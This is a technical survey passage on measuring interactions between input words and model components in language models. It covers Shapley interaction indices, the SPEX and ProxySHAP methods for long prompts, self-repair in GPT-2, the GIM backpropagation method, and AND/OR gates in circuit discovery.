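Still, Shapley–Taylor's zeros for individuals are accurate as separate effects, since nobody earns anything alone. It suits readers who want to know what each word does by itself, while Faith-Shap is for those who want to predict the effect of removing words. No second-order index can fully describe a three-word effect. Bordt and von Luxburg note that different models can have identical n-Shapley values when n is smaller than the number of features.

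### What does a negative interaction mean?

A negative interaction score can mean that two words duplicate each other or that one cancels the other's effect. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 for "great" and 1 for "superb". If 1 is its maximum output, it also gives 1 for the two words together. "Supposedly" gives 0 on its own and cancels the praise in "supposedly great".

| Words left in place | "great" and "superb" | "great" and "supposedly" |
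|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "great" only | 1 | 1 |
| the other word only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 |

In both columns, "great" adds 1 on its own and nothing when the other word is present, so the pair scores −1. The scores match even though one text is positive and the other isn't. All versions of the index agree here because there are only two words.

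Oh gives an example of the same problem in his 2026 taxonomy of feature behaviour. An "or" rule with both conditions met and an "and" rule with one condition unmet both produce an interaction of −0.25. Oh separates such cases by measuring three effects for each feature: its effect alone ($a$), its effect in context ($b$), and the effect of all the remaining features without it ($c$). The interaction is $b - a$. When the context weakens a feature, the feature is "redundant" if the remaining features push the output in the same direction and reproduce at least half of the lost effect. Otherwise it is "gated", meaning switched off.

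For "great", $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ in both columns. "Great" is redundant with "superb" because $c = 1$, and gated with "supposedly" because $c = 0$.

Oh tested this on models trained on data from known rules. Second-order n-Shapley values were good at finding interacting pairs, and about 94% of their top-ranked pairs were real. Identifying the kind of interaction required more information:

| Information used | Gated cases correct | Redundant cases correct | All cases correct |
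|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's own score and pair score | 0% | 0% | 49–50% |
| Oh's three measurements | 76% | 74% | 86–88% |
| Shapley scores, including the total for all other features | 73% | 89% | 88–91% |
| Shapley scores, including the sign of the partner's own score | 75% | 99% | 91–94% |

The zeros in the first row come from the design of the test. A rule that always answered "gated" would get every gated case right, so this rule must have avoided both labels because it couldn't tell them apart. The last two rows show that a full table of Shapley scores contains the missing information. In the example above, the partner's own score is 1 for "superb" and 0 for "supposedly", a difference that readers will miss if they look only at pair scores.

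Positive scores are ambiguous too. In DistilBERT, Janizek and colleagues found positive scores for "not bad", where "not" reverses "bad", and also for "terrible" and "awful", which duplicate each other. Oh's tests used synthetic functions and tabular data, so nobody has yet shown how accurate the labels are for words in a language model.

### What takes the place of a removed word?

Every coalition value is the model's output for a text with some words missing, so a researcher has to decide how to remove them. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) both test interaction scores on versions of DistilBERT that judge film reviews, but *SVARM-IQ* deletes the words and *SHAP-IQ* masks them. Deleting "not" from "this film is not bad" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "bad" leaves "this film is not", which sounds unfinished. Masking keeps the sentence the same length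 and shows the model that something is missing.

Dhamdhere and colleagues replace removed words with a fixed stand-in, such as a zero embedding or a word outside the vocabulary. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images, and they block the model's attention to removed tokens instead of replacing them. They keep the answer instructions in every coalition so that only the question and the image receive scores. As a result, the instructions' interactions with the other words are included in those words' scores.

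These choices can change an interaction's size and even its sign. Sarpong and Commey call the definition of coalition values often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Their running example, $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, has an interaction of $(1 - x'_1)(1 - x'_2)$ relative to the baseline $(x'_1, x'_2)$:

| Baseline | Interaction |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | −1 |

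With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature already has its actual value when it is "removed", so it can't interact with anything.

The same thing happens with words. In the "not bad" table, "not" alone scores −0.2. Suppose we fill the gap after "not" with typical adjectives from film reviews, most of them positive, and average the outputs. "Not" might then score −0.5, because "not great" and "not funny" are criticisms. If the other values stay the same, the interaction rises from 1.6 to 1.9.

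Filling in likely words can also make features appear to interact when the model only adds them. Suppose a model adds two features that average zero and always have the same value in the data. At $(1, 1)$, replacing a removed feature independently of the other gives an output of 1 for either feature alone and 2 for both, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If we instead replace the removed feature with its expected value given the other, we put back the 1 we removed. Either feature alone then gives 2, and the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. A language model that fills the gap after "New" with "York" would make those two words look redundant in the same way.

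Independent filling avoids these false interactions, but it can create texts that nobody would write. Oh compared the two approaches on a synthetic problem with correlated features and found that filling in likely values made the truly interacting pair harder to find.

### Reducing the number of model runs

An exact score requires running the model on every coalition, which takes 1,024 runs for 10 words, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features, and interaction scores use the same coalitions.

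The simplest way to save runs is to sample random orders of the words and calculate each pair's mixed difference given the words that come before it. Each pair takes up to four runs per order. In their experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues instead select the features with the highest Shapley values or Integrated Gradients scores and apply the exact formula only to those. This could discard words that matter in an interaction. For example, "bad" in "not bad" has a Shapley value of 0, so it would be among the first words dropped.

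*SHAP-IQ* uses each run to estimate every score. It draws random coalitions, multiplies each output by a weight that depends on which members of the group are present, and averages the results. *SVARM-IQ* reduces the noise by sorting the sampled coalitions into sets of similar ones and averaging within each set. Interactions among more features are still much harder to estimate. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for one common way of drawing coalitions, the bound on the variance grows with $n^{k-1}$ for groups of $k \geq 2$ out of $n$ features. With 100 words, keeping the same bound for triples as for pairs takes 100 times as many runs.

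Researchers can also fit a regression to the samples. KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values, finds the single-feature scores that best predict the sampled outputs. Faith-Shap is defined as the solution to a regression over all coalitions, so researchers can estimate it by adding pairs to the fit and using only a sample of coalitions. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) reports that a single regression doesn't converge to the original interaction index, and instead solves a separate regression for each group size in turn.

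Thies and colleagues describe regression as accurate but too demanding for large inputs. A 100-word text has 5,050 word and pair scores, so a plain regression needs thousands of runs to determine them all. One alternative is to fit a simpler stand-in model whose interactions are easy to calculate. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) applies this approach to small tabular datasets, where it ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than *KernelSHAP-IQ* at similar accuracy. The scores are exact only for the stand-in. If the stand-in's coalition values are off by up to $\varepsilon$, a pair's score can be off by up to $4\varepsilon$, because each pair score combines four coalition values.

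Averaging over a sample of replacement values adds its own error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a ten-feature function with a single interaction among either three or seven features. They included every coalition but estimated each one's value from a sample of replacements. With too few samples, the scores showed smaller interactions that didn't exist. In the three-feature case, these disappeared with more samples. In the seven-feature case, the real interaction was clearly detectable, but measuring it precisely would have required an impractical number of samples.

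## Can interactions be found in long prompts to large models?

Researchers can find interactions in prompts of about 1,000 words, provided that a small number of interactions account for most of the changes in the output. Checking every group of words is impossible at that length:

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about $10^{30}$ |
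| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about $10^{301}$ |

If each model run took a tenth of a second, measuring every pair of words in a 1,000-word prompt once, with all the other words missing, would take 14 hours. Adding the triples would take more than six months. Indices that average over contexts need many more runs.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on tens of thousands of masked prompts and infers from the outputs which groups matter, so it doesn't have to go through the groups one by one.

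### The output as a sum over masks

Let $v(S)$ again be the output when the words in $S$ stay in place and a mask token replaces the others. SPEX uses the Fourier expansion of $v$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, c(T), \qquad c(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

Every group of words $T$ has a coefficient $c(T)$. The expansion adds the coefficient if an even number of the group's words are present and subtracts it if the number is odd.

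In the invented "not bad" example, the coefficients are −0.1 for the empty group, −0.3 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.4 for the pair. When both words are present, the single-word terms change sign and the pair's term doesn't, so the output is −0.1 + 0.3 − 0 + 0.4 = 0.6.

Multiplying $c(T)$ by $(-2)^{|T|}$ gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which is the group's mixed difference averaged equally over all contexts. For "not" and "bad" the index is 4 × 0.4, or 1.6 as before. Other formulas convert the coefficients into Shapley interaction indices.

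The Möbius transform describes the same outputs but is more sensitive to noise. A Möbius term for five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so their errors build up, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages outputs. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search method based on the Möbius transform failed in practice for this reason.

### Decoding the large coefficients

SPEX assumes that most coefficients are close to zero, which is called sparsity, and that the large ones belong to small groups.

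It starts by connecting each word at random to some of eight imaginary switches. A word stays in the prompt if an odd number of its switches are on. The switches have 256 settings, which give 256 masked prompts. Applying the Fourier formula to the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each of which adds up all the coefficients in one "bin":

$$U(j) = \sum_{T \text{ in bin } j} c(T)$$

All $2^n$ coefficients fall into these bins, but a bin often contains only one large coefficient. If 80 large coefficients are scattered at random, each has a 73% chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX uses three independent sets of switches, so about 2% of the large coefficients would share a bin with another large one in all three.

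The total shows the coefficient's size but not its group. To find the group, SPEX reruns the 256 prompts with a chosen set of words flipped, masking the ones that were present and restoring the ones that were masked. This reverses the sign of $c(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of the flipped words, so each flipped set gives one yes-or-no answer about the group's members. Ten answers can identify one word among 1,000, and SPEX uses about 50 to identify groups of up to five words.

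The small coefficients in the same bin will make some answers wrong. To tolerate these errors, SPEX takes its flipped sets from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by a noisy line. A standard decoder then recovers the group. With the settings in the paper, decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of words in the group plus the number of wrong answers is at most five, so the decoder can recover a group of three words despite two wrong answers.

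SPEX then subtracts each identified coefficient from the bins that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so decoding repeats until it finds no new coefficients.

For a prompt of 1,000 words, the design uses three sets of switches, with 256 settings per set and 56 versions of each setting (one original and 55 flipped), for a total of 43,008 runs. For a text of 8 to 11 words, the same design takes 16,128 runs, more than the maximum of 2,048 possible masked versions, so the method saves work only on longer inputs.

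### How well does SPEX predict masked outputs?

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In one, DistilBERT judged the sentiment of film reviews. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting facts in a paragraph. For the questions, SPEX explained how likely the model was to give its original answer after masking.

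They used the coefficients to predict outputs for 10,000 new random masks per text and measured accuracy with $R^2$. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average output.

| Task and features | SPEX | Best method with one score per feature | Best earlier interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
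| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

On short inputs, earlier interaction methods do about as well as SPEX, and sometimes better. Its main advantage is that it still runs where they take too long. The table marks these cases with dashes. SPEX's lead over single-feature scores varies, and for DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words it was small, only 0.48 against 0.44.

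The single-feature scores in the table come from linear models fitted to the masked outputs. SHAP did much worse, with an $R^2$ of −17.3 on the longest reviews. This is expected because Shapley values are designed to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the output for masked versions.

### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by adding a second assumption, called hierarchy. Hierarchy means that if a group has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too.

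They checked this by running SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until $R^2$ passed 0.9. They then listed the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time from each. The remaining group was also on the list more than 80% of the time.

Decision trees are good at learning such patterns. A tree splits the data on one feature, then splits each part on another, so it builds large groups out of smaller ones. ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of trees in which each one corrects the errors left by those before it. The method has four steps:

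1. Run the model on randomly masked prompts.
2. Fit the trees to predict the output from the list of words that are present.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.
4. Refit those coefficients to the original outputs if this improves the predictions.

The third step needs no further model runs. Suppose a tree splits on word $i$, and a group $T$ without that word has coefficient $L$ in the branch where the word is absent and $R$ in the branch where it is present. The coefficients for the whole tree are

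$$c(T) = \frac{L + R}{2}, \qquad c(T \cup \{i\}) = \frac{L - R}{2}$$

For a tree that splits on "not" and then on "bad", the coefficient of "bad" is 0.4 without "not" and −0.4 with it. The formulas give 0 for "bad" and 0.4 for the pair, as above.

Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression with one score per feature. In the sentiment and image-caption tests, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Total time fell by a smaller factor, three to five, because fitting the trees also takes time.

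It's unclear how large the language models in these tests were, because the main text lists models with 8 billion parameters for HotpotQA and DROP, while the appendix lists one with 3 billion.

### Interactions between attention heads

ProxySPEX can also treat a model's attention heads as the features. Butler and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about American history. They took three neighbouring layers at a time, 96 heads in total, and switched off random subsets of those heads 5,000 times. They used ProxySPEX to explain the model's accuracy on 120 questions. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU for each group of layers.

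They then used the fitted interactions to decide which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions. At every level of pruning they reported, this model was more accurate than one pruned with LASSO or the best of 5,000 random choices of heads. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three, mostly because of interactions between heads in the same layer.

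The test set is so small that one question changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point. The experiment also couldn't detect interactions between early and late layers, because it never switched off heads in both at once.

### Correcting the trees' mistakes

Interactions read off the trees may differ from the model's own. In their 2026 paper, Thies and colleagues propose a method called ProxySHAP, which estimates the difference. Let $\hat v$ be the trees' prediction. Because Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are linear, the score of a group $S$ splits exactly into two parts:

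$$I_S(v) = I_S(\hat v) + I_S(v - \hat v)$$

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly from the trees. For the second, it estimates the interactions in the trees' errors on the sampled prompts, using the weighted average from *SHAP-IQ*.

Suppose the trees give "not" and "bad" an interaction of 1.3 instead of 1.6. The errors then contain an interaction of 0.3, and adding it gives the right score. But an estimate from too few runs might be −0.2 or 0.8, and adding either would make the score less accurate.

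Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction only when there are fewer than 30 features or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$ for groups of up to $k$ features. For triples in a 100-word text, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 runs. In their tests on tabular data, the correction improved pair scores for up to 90 features, given enough runs. It made triple scores worse above 30 features, even with the largest number of runs they tested.

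ProxySHAP also skips the Fourier coefficients. A tree of depth $d$ can have up to $4^d$ of them, or 65,536 at a depth of 8, so ProxySPEX drops the small ones and loses some accuracy. ProxySHAP instead adds the contribution of each leaf (an end point of the tree) directly to the index. In most cases this was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually came closer to the exact scores than ProxySPEX and *KernelSHAP-IQ*, often by orders of magnitude. *KernelSHAP-IQ* was sometimes the most accurate on pairs when there were about 30 features and many runs. The comparison used default settings for both tree methods, whereas Butler and colleagues tuned theirs for each input.

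The results provide little evidence about long prompts. The only text model was DistilBERT on film reviews. The datasets with more than 1,000 features were tabular, and the models explained on them were boosted trees, which gives a tree-based method an advantage.

The test closest to a long prompt used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, with about 60 to 72 image patches and words. ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and the original regression method for the same number of runs. In this test, the correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the result.

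### What if the assumptions fail?

If many coefficients are large, several of them share each bin and SPEX can't separate them. Whether this happens depends partly on how the words interact. The model that responds only to the full phrase "over the moon" has a single Möbius term but eight Fourier coefficients of size 1/8. A model that responds only to a full ten-word phrase has 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024, which are too many and too small for SPEX to find.

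Kang and colleagues cite the small number of coefficients SPEX found as a sign of sparsity. It found 370 on average in reviews of 8 to 15 words, and only 82 in reviews of more than 1,024 words. However, SPEX can only return what it decodes from 768 bins, so its list will be short even if the model's behaviour isn't sparse. Since $R^2$ fell from 1.00 to 0.71 over the same range, SPEX may have missed more of the interactions in the long reviews.

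The evidence for hierarchy has a similar weakness. In "over the moon", no word or pair has any effect without the rest, but every subgroup's coefficient is as large as that of the full phrase, so the phrase would pass the hierarchy test perfectly. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the smaller groups matter by themselves. The test also covered only DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text.

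Exclusive-or, by contrast, has no hierarchy, because its only non-zero coefficients are those of the empty group and the pair. Splitting a tree on either input alone doesn't help, because the average output is 0.5 whether that input is on or off. Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem by showing that boosted trees did poorly on artificial functions made of ten random groups of five features and no smaller groups. SPEX doesn't depend on hierarchy, so it is better suited to such functions.

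Negation in "not bad" is an intermediate case. The pair has the largest coefficient, "not" has a large one and "bad" has none. A tree can still find the pair by splitting on "not" first.

### What does good reconstruction show?

A high $R^2$ shows that the explanation predicts the model's output on randomly masked text. This text is very different from the original prompt because each word has a 50% chance of being masked. For a 1,000-word prompt, more than 99% of the test prompts keep between 450 and 550 words.

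An explanation can therefore score well on randomly masked prompts and still miss much of the output for the full prompt. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output for the word "great" and another 1 for a complete ten-word phrase, so a full prompt containing both has an output of 2. A random mask that keeps each word with probability 1/2 preserves the whole phrase only once in 1,024 times. An explanation that includes only "great" would have an $R^2$ of about 0.996 but miss half of the output for the full prompt.

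Removal tests help with this, since they start from the full prompt. Butler and colleagues masked the features each method chose and reran the model. Masking the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than masking those chosen by LASSO. This shows that modeling interactions helps select important words, though it doesn't confirm any particular interaction.

Agreement with human labels is weaker evidence. In HotpotQA, people have labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions for each question contained a larger share of labelled sentences than those of two earlier methods. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. But in the comparison with earlier methods, a labelled sentence listed by itself also gets the top score, so a method could do well without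 finding any interactions between sentences.

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) raise the related objection that the labels are a flat list, while SPEX produces combinations. Yu is also one of the researchers behind SPEX. Sanchez and Yu add that the combinations are hard to interpret, that the tests cover only a handful of datasets, and that nobody has shown how to use the interactions to improve a model's reasoning.

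One example in the SPEX paper comes close to such a test. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. The last sentence of the problem says that pulling the lever may strain you, because you haven't stretched. The model has to say whether it's true that you should not pull the lever. Llama-3.2-3B was right only 11.8% of the time. According to SPEX, many words in the last sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer, even though the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

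### Outputs or weights?

To find interactions between words in a prompt, SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP need only the model's outputs, whereas Integrated Hessians needs its weights. Kang and colleagues could therefore also apply SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model that got the altered trolley problem wrong 92.1% of the time. The two mentions of "trolley" interacted with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer. This fits their suggestion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, but they didn't test that explanation by changing those words.

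However, the output has to be a number. In the trolley example, it was the difference between the log probabilities of "True" and "False". To explain a longer answer in the same way, a researcher needs the probability of that exact answer after each masked prompt, so a service that returns only text isn't enough. To study attention heads, the researcher has to switch them off, which requires access to the model's internals.

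## Why does testing one part at a time miss parts that back each other up?

If either of two parts is enough to produce an output, removing one doesn't change the output, because the other still produces it. Both parts get a score of zero, although the output depends on having at least one of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner. The prisoner would have died even if one of them had not fired, so if we tested one soldier at a time, we would conclude that neither was responsible.

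The capped sum $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ is such a case. Its gradients are zero because of saturation, and its ablation scores are zero because of a negative interaction, so redundancy is both saturation and interaction. Better estimates of single-part effects, such as the Hessian corrections to attribution patching, can't reveal this redundancy because each single-part effect really is zero.

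### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first noticed this problem in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, three attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name's logit exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57, and that removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. It also reports that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

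In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after removing entire layers and called it the Hydra effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for it in ordinary text by removing one head at a time from models of several families and sizes. The paper compares the drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit drops by only 0.2 without it, other parts have made up for the other 0.3.

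Many heads in later layers showed such self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. On average the repair was incomplete, which Rushing and Nanda find reassuring for circuit searches, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out when their scores are too low. But components near the cutoff could end up on the wrong side of it.

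Some of the repair requires no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides its running vector by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. If no other component changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

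where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Replacing a head's output with zeros distorts the scale most, so they suggest using other replacements or holding the scale fixed.

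### How attention hides its own inputs

Edin, Christensen and colleagues found another source of self-repair inside attention in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.

The weights come from a softmax over attention scores. If we remove the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which carries the same value, and the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score has no effect either. If we remove both, all the weight goes to the third position and the output drops to 0.

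The gradient misses both scores too. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, $z$ the output, and $g_j = \partial z / \partial s_j$ the effect of a little more weight on that position. Raising $a_j$ raises $s_j$ at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and lowers every other weight $s_k$ at the rate $s_k s_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = g_j\, s_j(1 - s_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} g_k\, s_k s_j$$

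The weights add up to 1, so $1 - s_j$ is the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Each term compares position $j$ with another position. The term is small if the other position gets almost no weight, or if more weight there would have the same effect on the output. In the example, $g$ is 1, 1 and 0, so the gradient for the first score is

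$$0.5 \times \big[0.5 \times (1 - 1) + 0 \times (1 - 0)\big] = 0$$

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Edin and colleagues prove that if $g$ is the same at every position with a weight above some small $\epsilon$, the gradient for each of those positions is at most $\epsilon\, s_j \sum_k |g_j - g_k|$, where the sum runs over the remaining positions.

Each attention weight here is 0.5, where the softmax is steepest, but the gain at one position cancels the loss at the other. Recomputing the weights exactly, as AtP\* does, would still give zero. AtP\* corrects a different problem, saturated attention, in which one position holds nearly all the weight and the softmax is flat.

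### GIM: changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method meant to estimate what would happen if several interacting parts changed together. The model runs as usual, but GIM changes three steps of backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients.

**Softmax temperature.** GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the weights before taking the softmax gradient. This spreads the weight more evenly, so positions with different values count for more. For scores of 6, 6 and 0, the weights change from about 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001 to 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. With these new weights, the gradient formula gives 0.012 for each of the first two scores instead of 0.0006.

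**Frozen normalization.** GIM treats the scale $S$ as a constant, so the gradient no longer includes the amplification of everything else.

When the model multiplies a query by a key that depends on the same input, gradient times input gives twice the true effect of setting that input to zero. Suppose the input is 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5. The query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180, so setting the input to zero removes 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by the input gives 360. The same error occurs with $x^2$. GIM divides the gradient by two, which brings the estimate to 180.

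GIM's division underestimates the effect of a component that feeds only the query. If such a component contributes 12 to the query, removing that contribution would lower the product by 180. The ordinary gradient estimates this drop correctly, but GIM would halve the estimate to 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

GIM takes about as much computation as edge attribution patching (EAP). On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM's average CPR, which measures how much performance the circuits recover, was 2.13, compared with 0.93 for EAP and 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG. GIM came first in ten of eleven combinations of model and task, and exact patching of single edges narrowly beat it in the other. On CMD, which measures how closely the circuits match the full model, GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07.

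Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, which raises its CPR but doesn't improve its CMD. They consider CMD flawed because a method can score worse for correctly finding harmful components. But a CPR above 1 means the circuits do better than the full model, so GIM's higher CPR doesn't show that it describes the model's normal behaviour more accurately.

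### Does the temperature change matter?

Edin and colleagues tested the temperature change directly by looking for heads that spread their attention over positions with nearly equal $g$. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. The temperature-adjusted gradient came closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient did.

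The test shows that such cases are common, but it isn't independent evidence for the adjustment. The researchers chose cases that meet the condition under which gradients cancel, and they had developed the adjustment by looking for techniques that approximated joint removal.

They also removed each of GIM's three changes in turn and tested the resulting scores for input tokens. The table averages the results over five models and six datasets. The first column is the share of the output lost as the highest-scoring tokens are deleted, and the second is the share lost as the lowest-scoring ones are.

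| Version | Highest-scoring deleted (higher is better) | Lowest-scoring deleted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the temperature change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without division at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The temperature change, the part designed for attention self-repair, made the least difference, so most of GIM's advantage on input tokens seems to come from the other two changes. The researchers expect the results to carry over to circuits, but they didn't repeat this test there.

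### Why GIM does worse at scoring single heads

In their June 2026 paper on Hessian corrections, Zhang and Wang found that GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For the five most important heads in GPT-2's indirect-object task, GIM's error was 55% and attribution patching's was 18%. The exception was GPT-2 on the greater-than task, where GIM reduced the error from 44% to 41%.

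The two papers measure different effects. Zhang and Wang define a head's true effect as what happens when that head changes and all the others stay as they were. If two heads back each other up, each one's true effect is close to zero, so a method that gives both a high score is wrong by this test. The benchmark instead removes many edges at once, so it matters whether a circuit contains at least one of the two. Edin and colleagues note that the choice between estimating the single and the joint effect of attention scores also depends on what a given change to the model would affect, but GIM assumes that all interacting scores change together.

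Two things complicate the comparison. Zhang and Wang describe changing only the softmax step in their implementation of GIM, so it's unclear whether they included the other two changes. And in a separate test on Pythia-410M, which covered heads of all sizes, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching (2.6% against 4.4%).

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Whether a test finds redundant parts also depends on whether the model runs on the original prompt or a corrupted one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two procedures, noising and denoising. Noising, the usual form of activation patching, puts a corrupted activation into a run on the original prompt. Denoising restores one original activation in a run on the corrupted prompt.

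They divide the ways in which two inputs can affect a component into three types, named after logic gates. In the table, 1 means that an input has its original value and 0 that it has its corrupted value:

| First input | Second input | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and changes one input. The AND output falls to 0, but the OR output stays at 1, so noising finds AND inputs and misses OR inputs. Denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one input. This turns on the OR but not the AND, so denoising finds only the OR inputs of these two. Both procedures find ADDER inputs.

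Chen and colleagues build their toy OR gate from $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the standard example of saturation, with $x$ as the sum of the inputs. This function is flat at $x = 2$, where noising starts, and has a slope of 1 at $x = 0$, where denoising starts. Their AND gate, $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, is flat at 0 and has a slope of 1 at 2. A gradient taken at either starting point therefore misses the same inputs as the exact test that starts there.

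A search that permanently removes edges one at a time finds only one of an OR gate's two inputs. It removes the first input it tests because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. The order of the search determines which input ends up in the circuit.

To find all three types, Chen and colleagues run both procedures and add the results. For two inputs, half this sum is the Shapley value. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is the interaction, which is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. For EAP, this means adding the gradients at the two prompts, which is a crude version of EAP-IG that uses only the ends of the path.

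When a component has more than two inputs, removing one input and restoring one input can both fail to show which inputs matter. Suppose a component turns on when at least two of its three inputs are present. Removing one from the full set leaves it on, and restoring one to the empty set leaves it off, so both tests give all three inputs a score of zero. Averaging gradients along the path from the empty set to the full set could still detect the inputs, because the output changes partway along it.

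### What the gates look like in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues labeled an edge in GPT-2 small AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. This works only if the two procedures find circuits of about the same size, since a larger noising circuit would make some ADDER edges look like AND edges.

As a check, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

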